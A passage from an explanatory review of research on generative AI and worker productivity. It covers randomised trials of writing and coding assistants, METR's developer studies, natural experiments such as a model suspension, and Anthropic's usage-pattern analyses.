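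The tests so far are also narrow. Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" rather than calling them learning, because their participants answered questions about the same business problem minutes later and never had to solve a new one. Tests taken without AI also don't measure whether people got better at using AI, which may be the skill employers reward. And a test a week later can't show what happens to people who stop writing their own first drafts for years.

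### From set tasks to the working week

The tasks in the writing experiment suited ChatGPT unusually well. Noy and Zhang point out that each could be described completely in a short prompt, and that none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. When they surveyed their participants again two weeks later, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. People who used it at work rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment.

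Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers in their actual jobs at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave a random half of these workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings (not to be confused with GitHub's Copilot for programmers). The trial ran for six months in most firms. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

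Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving a licence cut that by an average of 1.3 hours, counting the tenth of licence holders who never opened the assistant. For people who became regular users because of the licence (using the assistant in at least half of the weeks), Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours. They answered about as many email conversations as before. People used the assistant most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change, and they completed as many documents as main author as before. They finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, but the estimate for all documents is too imprecise to show whether there was an effect overall.

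Under the bottleneck formula, these email savings give a total speedup over a 40-hour week of about 1.10 for regular users and 1.03 for the average licence holder. Both figures assume that people put the saved hours to equally good use, and the trial has no data on that. Microsoft's records show when people opened emails and edited documents, but not what they wrote or what it was worth to the firm.

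Dillon and colleagues think the changes were limited to email because people can reorganise their own inbox without asking anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or hand responsibility for a report to someone else. The median worker with a licence had only one close colleague who also had a licence. Workers with more licensed colleagues showed no clear difference from those with fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had the assistant. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving a tool to scattered individuals and changing nothing else. A firm that rebuilt its work around AI might gain much more, or might find that the work was unnecessary.

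The results also depend on who took part. The firms were large and keen enough to volunteer, but according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, most of them kept their highest-priority staff out of it because each participant had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. Use also varied widely between firms, from 6% of weeks in one to 75% in another. A worker's employer predicted use better than how the worker had spent their time before the trial. Part of the apparent effect of AI on office work therefore comes from particular managers, training sessions and habits, which the researchers could not observe.

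### One person for every task

All of these experiments assign every piece of work to a person and vary only the tool. Participants who pasted in ChatGPT's first answer therefore count as highly productive writers, even though a company might have decided it didn't need a writer for that press release. The design also keeps output tied to the number of people, as with the ten analysts whose attention limited how many reports their firm could produce, so these experiments cannot show what happens when that limit disappears.

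The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting a jump in capability. Participants used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and an early office assistant, mostly to ask for text or explanations, and none of them could hand a day's work to an agent. We also can't measure how fast AI improved by comparing results from different years, because the tasks, the people and the grading changed each time. For example, a gain of 1.24 standard deviations in Argentina in 2025 can't be directly compared with a smaller gain among American professionals in 2023.

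Researchers could measure the trend by giving the same tasks to similar people with each new generation of models. They could reasonably start with the press releases and delicate emails from 2023, because professionals have already graded versions written by people alone, by people with ChatGPT and by ChatGPT alone. New graders would have to mark the old texts alongside the new ones, in case standards have risen.

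## Randomised experiments on coding

Programming has the longest series of experiments on successive kinds of AI tool. Since 2022, researchers have tested autocomplete, then chat, then coding agents, though with different people and tasks each time. Code is also easier to grade than a sensitive email, because automatic tests can check whether it works.

### Autocomplete

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. A random 45 of them got GitHub Copilot. Timing ended when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which the participants could read. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

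Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The well-known "55.8% faster" figure means the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3 times. The 95% confidence interval for the time reduction was 21% to 89%. The averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The server was also a toy program that converted one piece of text into another without using a network, and the public code used to train the model probably included many like it.

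In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead. To decide whether to adopt Copilot, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each offered it to randomly chosen developers in 2022 or 2023, and they later shared their data. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the software. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

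That is a wide interval for nearly five thousand people, partly because output was so uneven. In most weeks, the typical Microsoft developer completed no pull requests. Few people took up the offer, which also widened the interval. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the invited developers had signed up, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. To get the effect on users, researchers divide the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If the invited group has 40 more users per hundred people and completes 10% more work, the effect per user is 25%, and any error in the 10% is also multiplied by two and a half.

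*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since appeared in *Management Science*, with the same estimate and a note that results varied across the three experiments. At Microsoft, the only company with data on seniority, recent hires and junior staff completed significantly more pull requests with Copilot, but long-serving and senior developers did not.

Developers can make more pull requests without doing more work, by splitting one change into two. Cui and colleagues reply that each company's customs keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Even so, more pull requests may not mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in non-randomised data that firms adopting agents had 23% more pull requests but no significant rise in completed projects.

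### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which was designed to avoid both artificial tasks and measures of output that can rise without more work getting done. The team recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code.

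Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, each expected to take up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task, so nobody could redefine the work to suit the tool. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour.

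When researchers randomise tasks instead of people, each developer works under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. This is how a trial with 16 people could produce a usable estimate from 246 tasks.

The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for random assignment having put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

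The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, which may make the work feel shorter, though the evidence on this was mixed.

We also can't correct such impressions by subtracting a standard amount, because Peng and colleagues found the opposite error. Their participants guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. This is one reason to be cautious about the threefold gains in speed that technical workers reported in METR's 2026 survey.

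### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings that they labelled by hand. They found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best.
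- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- Much of what mattered about a project was in the developers' heads, where the AI had no access to it.

The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including outdated models and cheating, and could not settle the other ten, which include lack of practice. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, though they might with longer experience. The trial was too small to test any single explanation properly.

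Distraction is another possible explanation. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby recalled opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. The recordings show somewhat more idle time when developers could use AI.

Several of the five supported explanations would not apply to a newcomer or a small new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general finding about AI. The developers in their study also had little to gain from a tool that explains unfamiliar code, whereas the junior staff at Microsoft had more to gain from one.

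They also had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but it typically left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. An AI like this can slow an expert down because she has to read and repair its work, yet a modest improvement could make it save her hours.

### The second METR trial

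METR started a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were spreading. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's estimates and gives reasons not to trust them.

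| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but random error is a smaller problem than an unrepresentative sample. METR (2026) concluded that the people and tasks in the trial were no longer representative, for several reasons, all due to the growing use of AI or the trial's budget.

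More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because random assignment might force them to work without AI. One developer avoided tasks that they expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI harder to accept. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to work without AI, including one who completed none of those tasks.

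Agents also made working time hard to record. A developer may set an agent to work on one task and spend the next 40 minutes on another. If she counts those minutes towards the first task, AI looks slower than it was. If she leaves them out, she may omit time she spent checking on the agent. Some developers also said that the finished work for the same task differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

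METR thinks its developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on conversations with them. It considers its data very weak evidence of how much more they gained.

### How withheld tasks hide a gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves a tenth of the time on eight of them. The other two suit an agent so well that she needs only an hour for each.

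| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 32 hours | 28.8 hours | −10% |
| Two tasks that suit an agent | 8 hours | 2 hours | −75% |
| All ten tasks | 40 hours | 30.8 hours | −23% |

She keeps the two tasks out of the trial because they are the ones she least wants to do by hand. The researchers randomise and measure the other eight correctly, but they report a saving of 10%, less than half the true figure. Random assignment only protects the comparison between tasks that enter the trial, so it can't correct for tasks that were left out.

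Withholding tasks can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. If the eight ordinary tasks take her 5% longer with AI, she still saves 11% of her time over all ten, but the trial shows a 5% slowdown.

If the agent improves until five of the ten tasks suit it, and the saving on the others stays at 10%, her total falls to 23 hours, a saving of 42.5%. But if she withholds all five from the trial, the measured saving is still 10%. A trial with this fault could therefore miss a large jump in capability, because tasks drop out of the sample once the agent becomes very good at them.

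METR points out that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. In the example, though, two tasks in ten were enough to hide most of the gain.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) found a time saving of 6% across METR's whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. To account for work missing from the sample, TFD assumed that half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. The true saving could still be higher, even though TFD deliberately leaned towards a large effect at each step, because the estimate is extrapolated from tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. It doesn't cover tasks that take two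 hours with AI but would take twenty without it.

### The code and the person who wrote it

Saving time on a piece of code is worth less if the next person needs longer to change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

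People who inherited AI-assisted code worked slightly faster than those who inherited code written without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their finished code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, which deducts points for patterns known to make code hard to follow, but that difference was significant only when habitual AI users had written the original code. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. In the first phase, participants with AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, though Borg and colleagues describe only the second phase as a randomised trial.

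This is reassuring about autocomplete and chat, the tools these participants used, but nobody in the experiment handed the whole task to an agent. The experiment also covered only one added feature, so it cannot show what happens to a project after years of easily produced code. Borg and colleagues name needlessly large programs and developers who no longer understand what they have built as risks for later research to examine.

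Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied the second risk in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One randomly assigned group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt all the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

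Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The students then answered twelve unannounced questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming handed in first versions as good as those of stronger students, but understood their own code less well.

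Finally, both groups had to extend their games using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did a little better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot group did better. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the groups are no longer random. A student who built a good first version mostly by hand may be the better programmer, and controlling for scores on a short web programming quiz only partly accounts for that.

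Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit understood the least, though they chose that method rather than being assigned it. Most students still preferred the agent. As with the consultants in 2023, weak understanding matters most when a person has to notice the tool's mistakes.

Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a weak chatbot because students told to work without AI often use it anyway. Their design therefore included no group working without AI.

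### Changed capability or changed habit?

The loss of these control groups could be a sign that AI has become much more capable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, concludes from this loss that developers now rely on AI too heavily to work without it. But they may rely on it either because it has improved or because they have got used to it.

There are good reasons to suspect habit. Microsoft's trial of Copilot ended in May 2023 because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted one. Copilot then offered little more than autocomplete, so a control group can break down even without agents. METR's first trial also showed that people may like a tool that slows them down, since most of the developers kept using Cursor. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting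 used to taking an Uber, a comparison that is about effort and comfort as much as speed. The pay cut would have put people off even if neither the tools nor their habits had changed.

However, habit alone does not easily explain which tasks the developers withheld. Someone who merely disliked working without AI would want to avoid it on every task, but these developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time. An expected saving of eighteen hours out of twenty is also far larger than the average saving that developers in the first trial expected. The developers may be wrong again, since nobody timed the tasks they withheld. The returning developers' shift from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup also suggests that AI had become more useful, although the ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't.

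The refusals are some evidence that coding tools improved during 2025, but they are poor evidence of a sudden jump. Steady improvement would also make people unwilling to do tasks without AI for $50 an hour, and many might reach that point within a few months of each other.

Offering developers last year's model instead of the newest one would help separate the two explanations. Developers who are attached to AI by habit should object to losing it altogether but mind much less about using the older model. If they object because of what the newest model can do, they should dislike going back to the older one nearly as much as having no AI.

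Even when developers agree to work without AI, those who have delegated their coding for two years may have become slower at doing it themselves. The measured speedup from the same model would then grow every year, because developers were getting slower without it.

### Working around the missing control group

An employer can impose a no-AI condition that volunteers would refuse. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered such a trial with a large Indian IT services firm, which took away all participants' usual AI tools without warning. The Stanford-led team randomly assigned 849 employees to program without AI, 2,977 to use a weak model and 2,980 to choose from models that included stronger ones. It expected about 5,000 of these 6,806 employees to attend. Employees learned their group only when they logged in, so their assignment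 could not affect whether they attended.

Each participant had seven hours for fourteen programming tasks. For half the session they worked from precise specifications, and for the other half from transcripts of interviews with a colleague who could not program. The team also planned to run the same models on every task without a person. That would separate what the AI achieves alone from what a person adds, as the grades for ChatGPT's raw output did in the first writing experiment.

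The trial ended on 8 August 2026, and its registry entry, last updated two days later, lists no results. The team dropped every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the pasted specification. That makes sense in a study of what people contribute, but it removes the tasks on which AI saves the most time, as METR's developers also did. The results will therefore probably understate the gain in a job that still contains many such tasks.

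Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to make this estimate for software engineers. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

METR has tried replacing the no-AI group with people who use an older model. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which gives an AI model further training, run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

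Participants did not have to give up AI and could not withhold tasks, and random assignment spread their habits evenly across the two groups. The result is therefore more direct evidence that models are improving than any refusal to work without them. But this was one pilot on one task, and making a program run faster suits AI particularly well because the agent can time every attempt and try again. The pilot also compared only two models, so it can't show whether 1.8 is more than the usual gain from one generation to the next.

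## Evidence from rollouts, suspensions and model upgrades

Volunteers can leave an experiment rather than work without AI, but workers have no choice when their employer runs short of licences or a government blocks a model. These events change which tools people have for their ordinary work, and they often affect far more people than an experiment could recruit. Because access isn't randomly assigned, though, researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

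### Difference-in-differences

The usual method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to its Leeds office in March but not to its York office. The table shows how many reports each person finishes per week.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (assistant from March) | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| York (no assistant) | 8 | 9 | +1 |

Leeds improved by four reports with the assistant, but York improved by one without it. Subtracting York's change from Leeds's gives a difference-in-differences estimate of three reports. Comparing the two offices only in April would overstate the effect as five reports, because Leeds was already ahead.

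It is correct only if Leeds would also have gained one report without the assistant. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The offices may start at different levels, but nothing else may affect only one of them in the meantime. If Leeds got the assistant because it had just won a large client, some of the three reports are due to the client.

Nobody can observe Leeds in April without the assistant, so researchers look for indirect evidence. They check whether the offices' output moved together in earlier months, or they run a placebo test, which applies the same method to a date when nothing changed and should find no effect. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in reports or in percentages. York's extra report was a 12.5% rise, and if Leeds would have grown by the same percentage without the assistant, the effect is 2.75 reports instead of three.

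### A customer-support assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) applied the method to 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. The firm introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Everyone needed three hours of training and there were only two trainers, so members of the same team got access in different months. Between October 2020 and January 2021, the average share of a team with access rose from 5% to 70%.

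Support staff with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. But the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before getting it, and support staff get faster with experience. After adjusting for both, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant added 0.30 problems an hour, a gain of 15%.

The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%. The most skilled fifth resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

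The assistant probably helped novices by passing on what experienced colleagues did. Its developers had given top performers' chats extra weight in training. After it was introduced, weaker workers changed their wording more than stronger ones did, and the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

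Software failures made it possible to test whether people had learned from the assistant. When it stopped working for minutes or hours, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely showed this improvement, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but they reflect months of real work, whereas most experiments tested people without AI minutes or a week after a set task.

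Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could bias the result if they favoured people who were about to improve. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) avoids this problem by studying a similar assistant that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave to randomly chosen customer-service staff. The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, most of all for the lowest-rated staff.

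Both tools count as augmentation because they left a person in charge of every conversation, but they could still reduce employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the American firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. It would need those hours again only if customers asked for more help.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers could use two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The command line is a text window for giving a computer instructions. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January.

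They had no single comparison group whose output was sure to follow the same trend as these adopters', so they constructed one. They divided a sample of non-users into ten random groups and fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier records, relating the adopters' daily merged pull requests to those of the ten groups. They then used the model to predict, from the non-users' output after 5 January, how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

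Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These engineers already had autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gains from those tools.

A placebo test with a start date in October 2025 found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero, so adopters probably hadn't been pulling ahead for months. The test can't rule out a cause that began in January, such as a large new project that led engineers both to try an agent and to merge more code.

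Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. The researchers call this an association, because someone who spends the whole week coding has more occasions to use an agent and more code to merge. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

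A 24% increase in merged pull requests doesn't necessarily mean a 24% increase in value, because a pull request can be anything from a spelling correction to the replacement of a payment system. The count also omits the extra work created by code that later proves hard to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. After adopting agents that work alongside them, developers wrote 741% more lines of code and made 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases (packaged versions of a program). In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not.

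The three economists attribute the shrinking gains to the work people do at each later stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements.

### Work in unfamiliar languages

Merged pull requests don't show whether agents let people do work they could not do before, but Quispe and Xu's study of Claude Code and programming languages comes closer to answering that question. It compared developers who first used Claude Code between April and September 2025 with others who had not yet started but did so in the following months.

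In the month of adoption, developers began using 1.2 more new languages than expected, about four times their usual monthly number. A language counts as new if it had not appeared in their public work at any point since January 2024. The increase in the range of languages they used was partly temporary. It shrank from 2.5 languages in the first month to 1.2 in the second and 0.7 in the third, and later estimates drift towards zero.

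Among equally active developers, those who had worked in few programming languages started using two to three times as many new ones as those who had worked in many. An agent that removes the need to know a language would have this effect. When Quispe and Xu excluded code that listed Claude as co-author, about two thirds of the rise in the number of languages remained, so the rise did not come only from the agent's own output.

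Developers may still have installed the agent because they were starting a new project. Their activity had already risen slightly in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation. A placebo test set a year earlier found no effect, but it can't rule this out, because nobody was starting that project then. Quispe and Xu say that studying an outside event that affected access, such as a regional rollout, would give a firmer answer.

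If the agents did cause the change, they widened the range of software that people could deliver, without necessarily teaching anyone a programming language. An agent may automate the coding by writing every line of a new app, and also augment the developer's job by letting them take on a project that was previously out of reach.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers, and access did not return until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treats these 19 days as a natural experiment. Users kept their agent, Claude Code, and lost only its best model. Most fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real programming problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

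Claude Code can add the model's name to a pull request, so Hua could tell from public records which model a developer had used. The study compares 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. In the first group, Fable 5's share of Claude-labelled pull requests fell from 82% to under 1% during the suspension, then rose to only 27% afterwards.

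The main outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua averaged the rate over the periods with Fable 5, subtracted the rate during the suspension and adjusted for changes in the comparison group. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Hua also studied five upgrades from one Claude model to the next between April and September 2026, comparing 1,208 developers' work in the week before and the week after each upgrade. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Developers chose when to switch, so this part of the study is not a natural experiment.

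| Outcome | Fable 5 available, compared with suspended | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Requests that failed an automated check | no reliable estimate | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged requests per week | no reliable estimate | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

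The weekly count covers six upgrades and compares developers who switched with developers who did not. Every interval in the table includes zero. One of Hua's many alternative calculations showed a significant gain from Fable 5, of 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). That calculation counted all the developers' pull requests and gave each developer equal weight. With so many calculations, one such result could easily be chance.

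Hua's result does not contradict the 24% gain at Microsoft, because Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of starting to use a command-line agent, while Hua estimated the effect of giving a better model to people who already had an agent.

### Reasons for a flat merge rate

The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch already had 94.5% of their requests merged, and 84% of these developers had every request merged. A perfect model could have added at most 5.5 points, and probably less, because developers sometimes abandon requests when they change their minds or find that a colleague has fixed the problem. During the suspension, about 8% of the Fable 5 group's requests went unmerged. If the true effect were at the top of the estimated interval, Fable 5 would have gotten about half of those merged, which would be a large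 improvement.

Hua replies that measures with more room to improve did not change either. Before the upgrades, only about 77% of requests were merged within an hour, and 19% of those with automated checks failed at least one. This fairly answers the ceiling objection, but none of these measures includes the time a developer spends before opening a request. If she needs an hour to repair the old model's code and ten minutes to repair the new model's, the result in either case is one merged request that passes its checks.

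Merging is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, developers merged 95% of their own requests, and 90% of requests had no approval from anyone else. The median request was merged in under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but they may have been just as satisfied with slightly worse code. If better models mainly produce code that other people would accept more readily, a sample like this would hardly show it.

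The first period with Fable 5 lasted only three days, too short for most people to learn what a new model can do and change what they ask of it. After the suspension, people used Fable 5 for about a quarter of their labelled requests, partly because Anthropic limited its use until 7 July. Hua estimates the effect on requests that used Fable 5 at +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The upgrade study covers only a week with each new model.

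Developers may also have given the better model harder work. Suppose a developer's agent handles 100 ordinary tasks and she merges 95 of the results. When the model improves, she gives the agent 80 ordinary tasks and 20 hard ones.

| | Old model, old tasks | Old model, new tasks | New model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks merged | 95 of 100 | 76 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Hard tasks merged | none assigned | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
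| Merge rate | 95% | 86% | 95% |

The new model is nine points better on the same tasks, but comparing the first column with the last, as Hua's method does, would show no change.

Hua looked for such a shift and did not find one. After the upgrades, developers wrote descriptions of their requests that were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and announced new features about as often. These are rough measures of difficulty, since a difficult bug may take only one sentence to describe. Requests that used Fable 5 changed 16% more lines of code than the same developers' other requests, but the interval runs from 9% fewer to 48% more.

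Hua attributes the null result to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the result is correct for the work people were delegating that summer, but it is almost no evidence of what the models could have done with other work. METR's pilot supports this explanation, because Fable 5 sped people up on a fixed task with plenty of room for improvement, although METR compared it with an older model than the one in the suspension study.

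### How large a jump could go unseen

The weekly count of merged requests is the best of these measures for detecting a jump, because it has no ceiling. At the top of its interval, an average upgrade would raise output by 10.2%. The bottleneck formula converts this increase into a speedup of the work that the new model affects, assuming that developers use all the time they save to produce more requests of the usual kind.

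| Share of the working week that the new model affects | Speedup that would raise output by 10.2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 13 times |

If an upgrade helps with half of a developer's work week, the data rule out all but modest speedups. If it helps with only a tenth, it could make that work 13 times as fast and still fit within Hua's interval. Even larger speedups could go undetected if developers spend the saved time on testing or stop work early.

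Averaging makes it even harder to spot one exceptional model among ordinary ones. Hua calculates that a study would need between 650 and 1,500 developers who switched models to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change in the merge rate, and the largest upgrade had 458. Small gains can also add up unnoticed. The Opus models had four upgrades between April and September. Four gains of 2.4%, Hua's central estimate, would compound to 10%, and four gains of 10.2% would compound to 47%.

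A jump in capability of any size could leave the merge rate unchanged. If a new model could do a month's work alone but developers kept giving it the same small fixes, they would still merge about 95% of them.

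## What usage records and surveys show

The merge rate can't show whether people give a better model bigger tasks, but the company that runs the model can analyze their requests. Anthropic has published such analyses since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for and whether they work with it or hand the task over.

### Five patterns of conversation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the original method. They took a million conversations from one week of December 2024 on the free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai chat website. A Claude model classified each conversation by whether it might involve an occupational task and, if so, matched it to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in a US government database. The model also assigned the exchange one of five interaction patterns.

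| Pattern | What the person does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as reformatting a document, with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Passes on results, such as a program's error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
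| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve work they have already done | Augmentation |

To protect privacy, the researchers normally see only totals. They checked the model's labels on 150 conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and judged that it had picked the best pattern for 90.7% of them.

Even with accurate labels, the patterns can be very similar. Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration is a person who asks for a marketing strategy and then for some concrete metrics in it. In a later edition, Anthropic's example of the feedback loop is a person who asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The two exchanges have the same form, but task iteration counts as augmentation and the feedback loop as automation.

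### Automation takes the lead and loses it again

In the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, augmentation was more common than automation, by 57% to 43%. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that automation had become more common by August 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation was again more common.

| Claude.ai conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive pattern alone |
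|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 57% | 43% | 27% |
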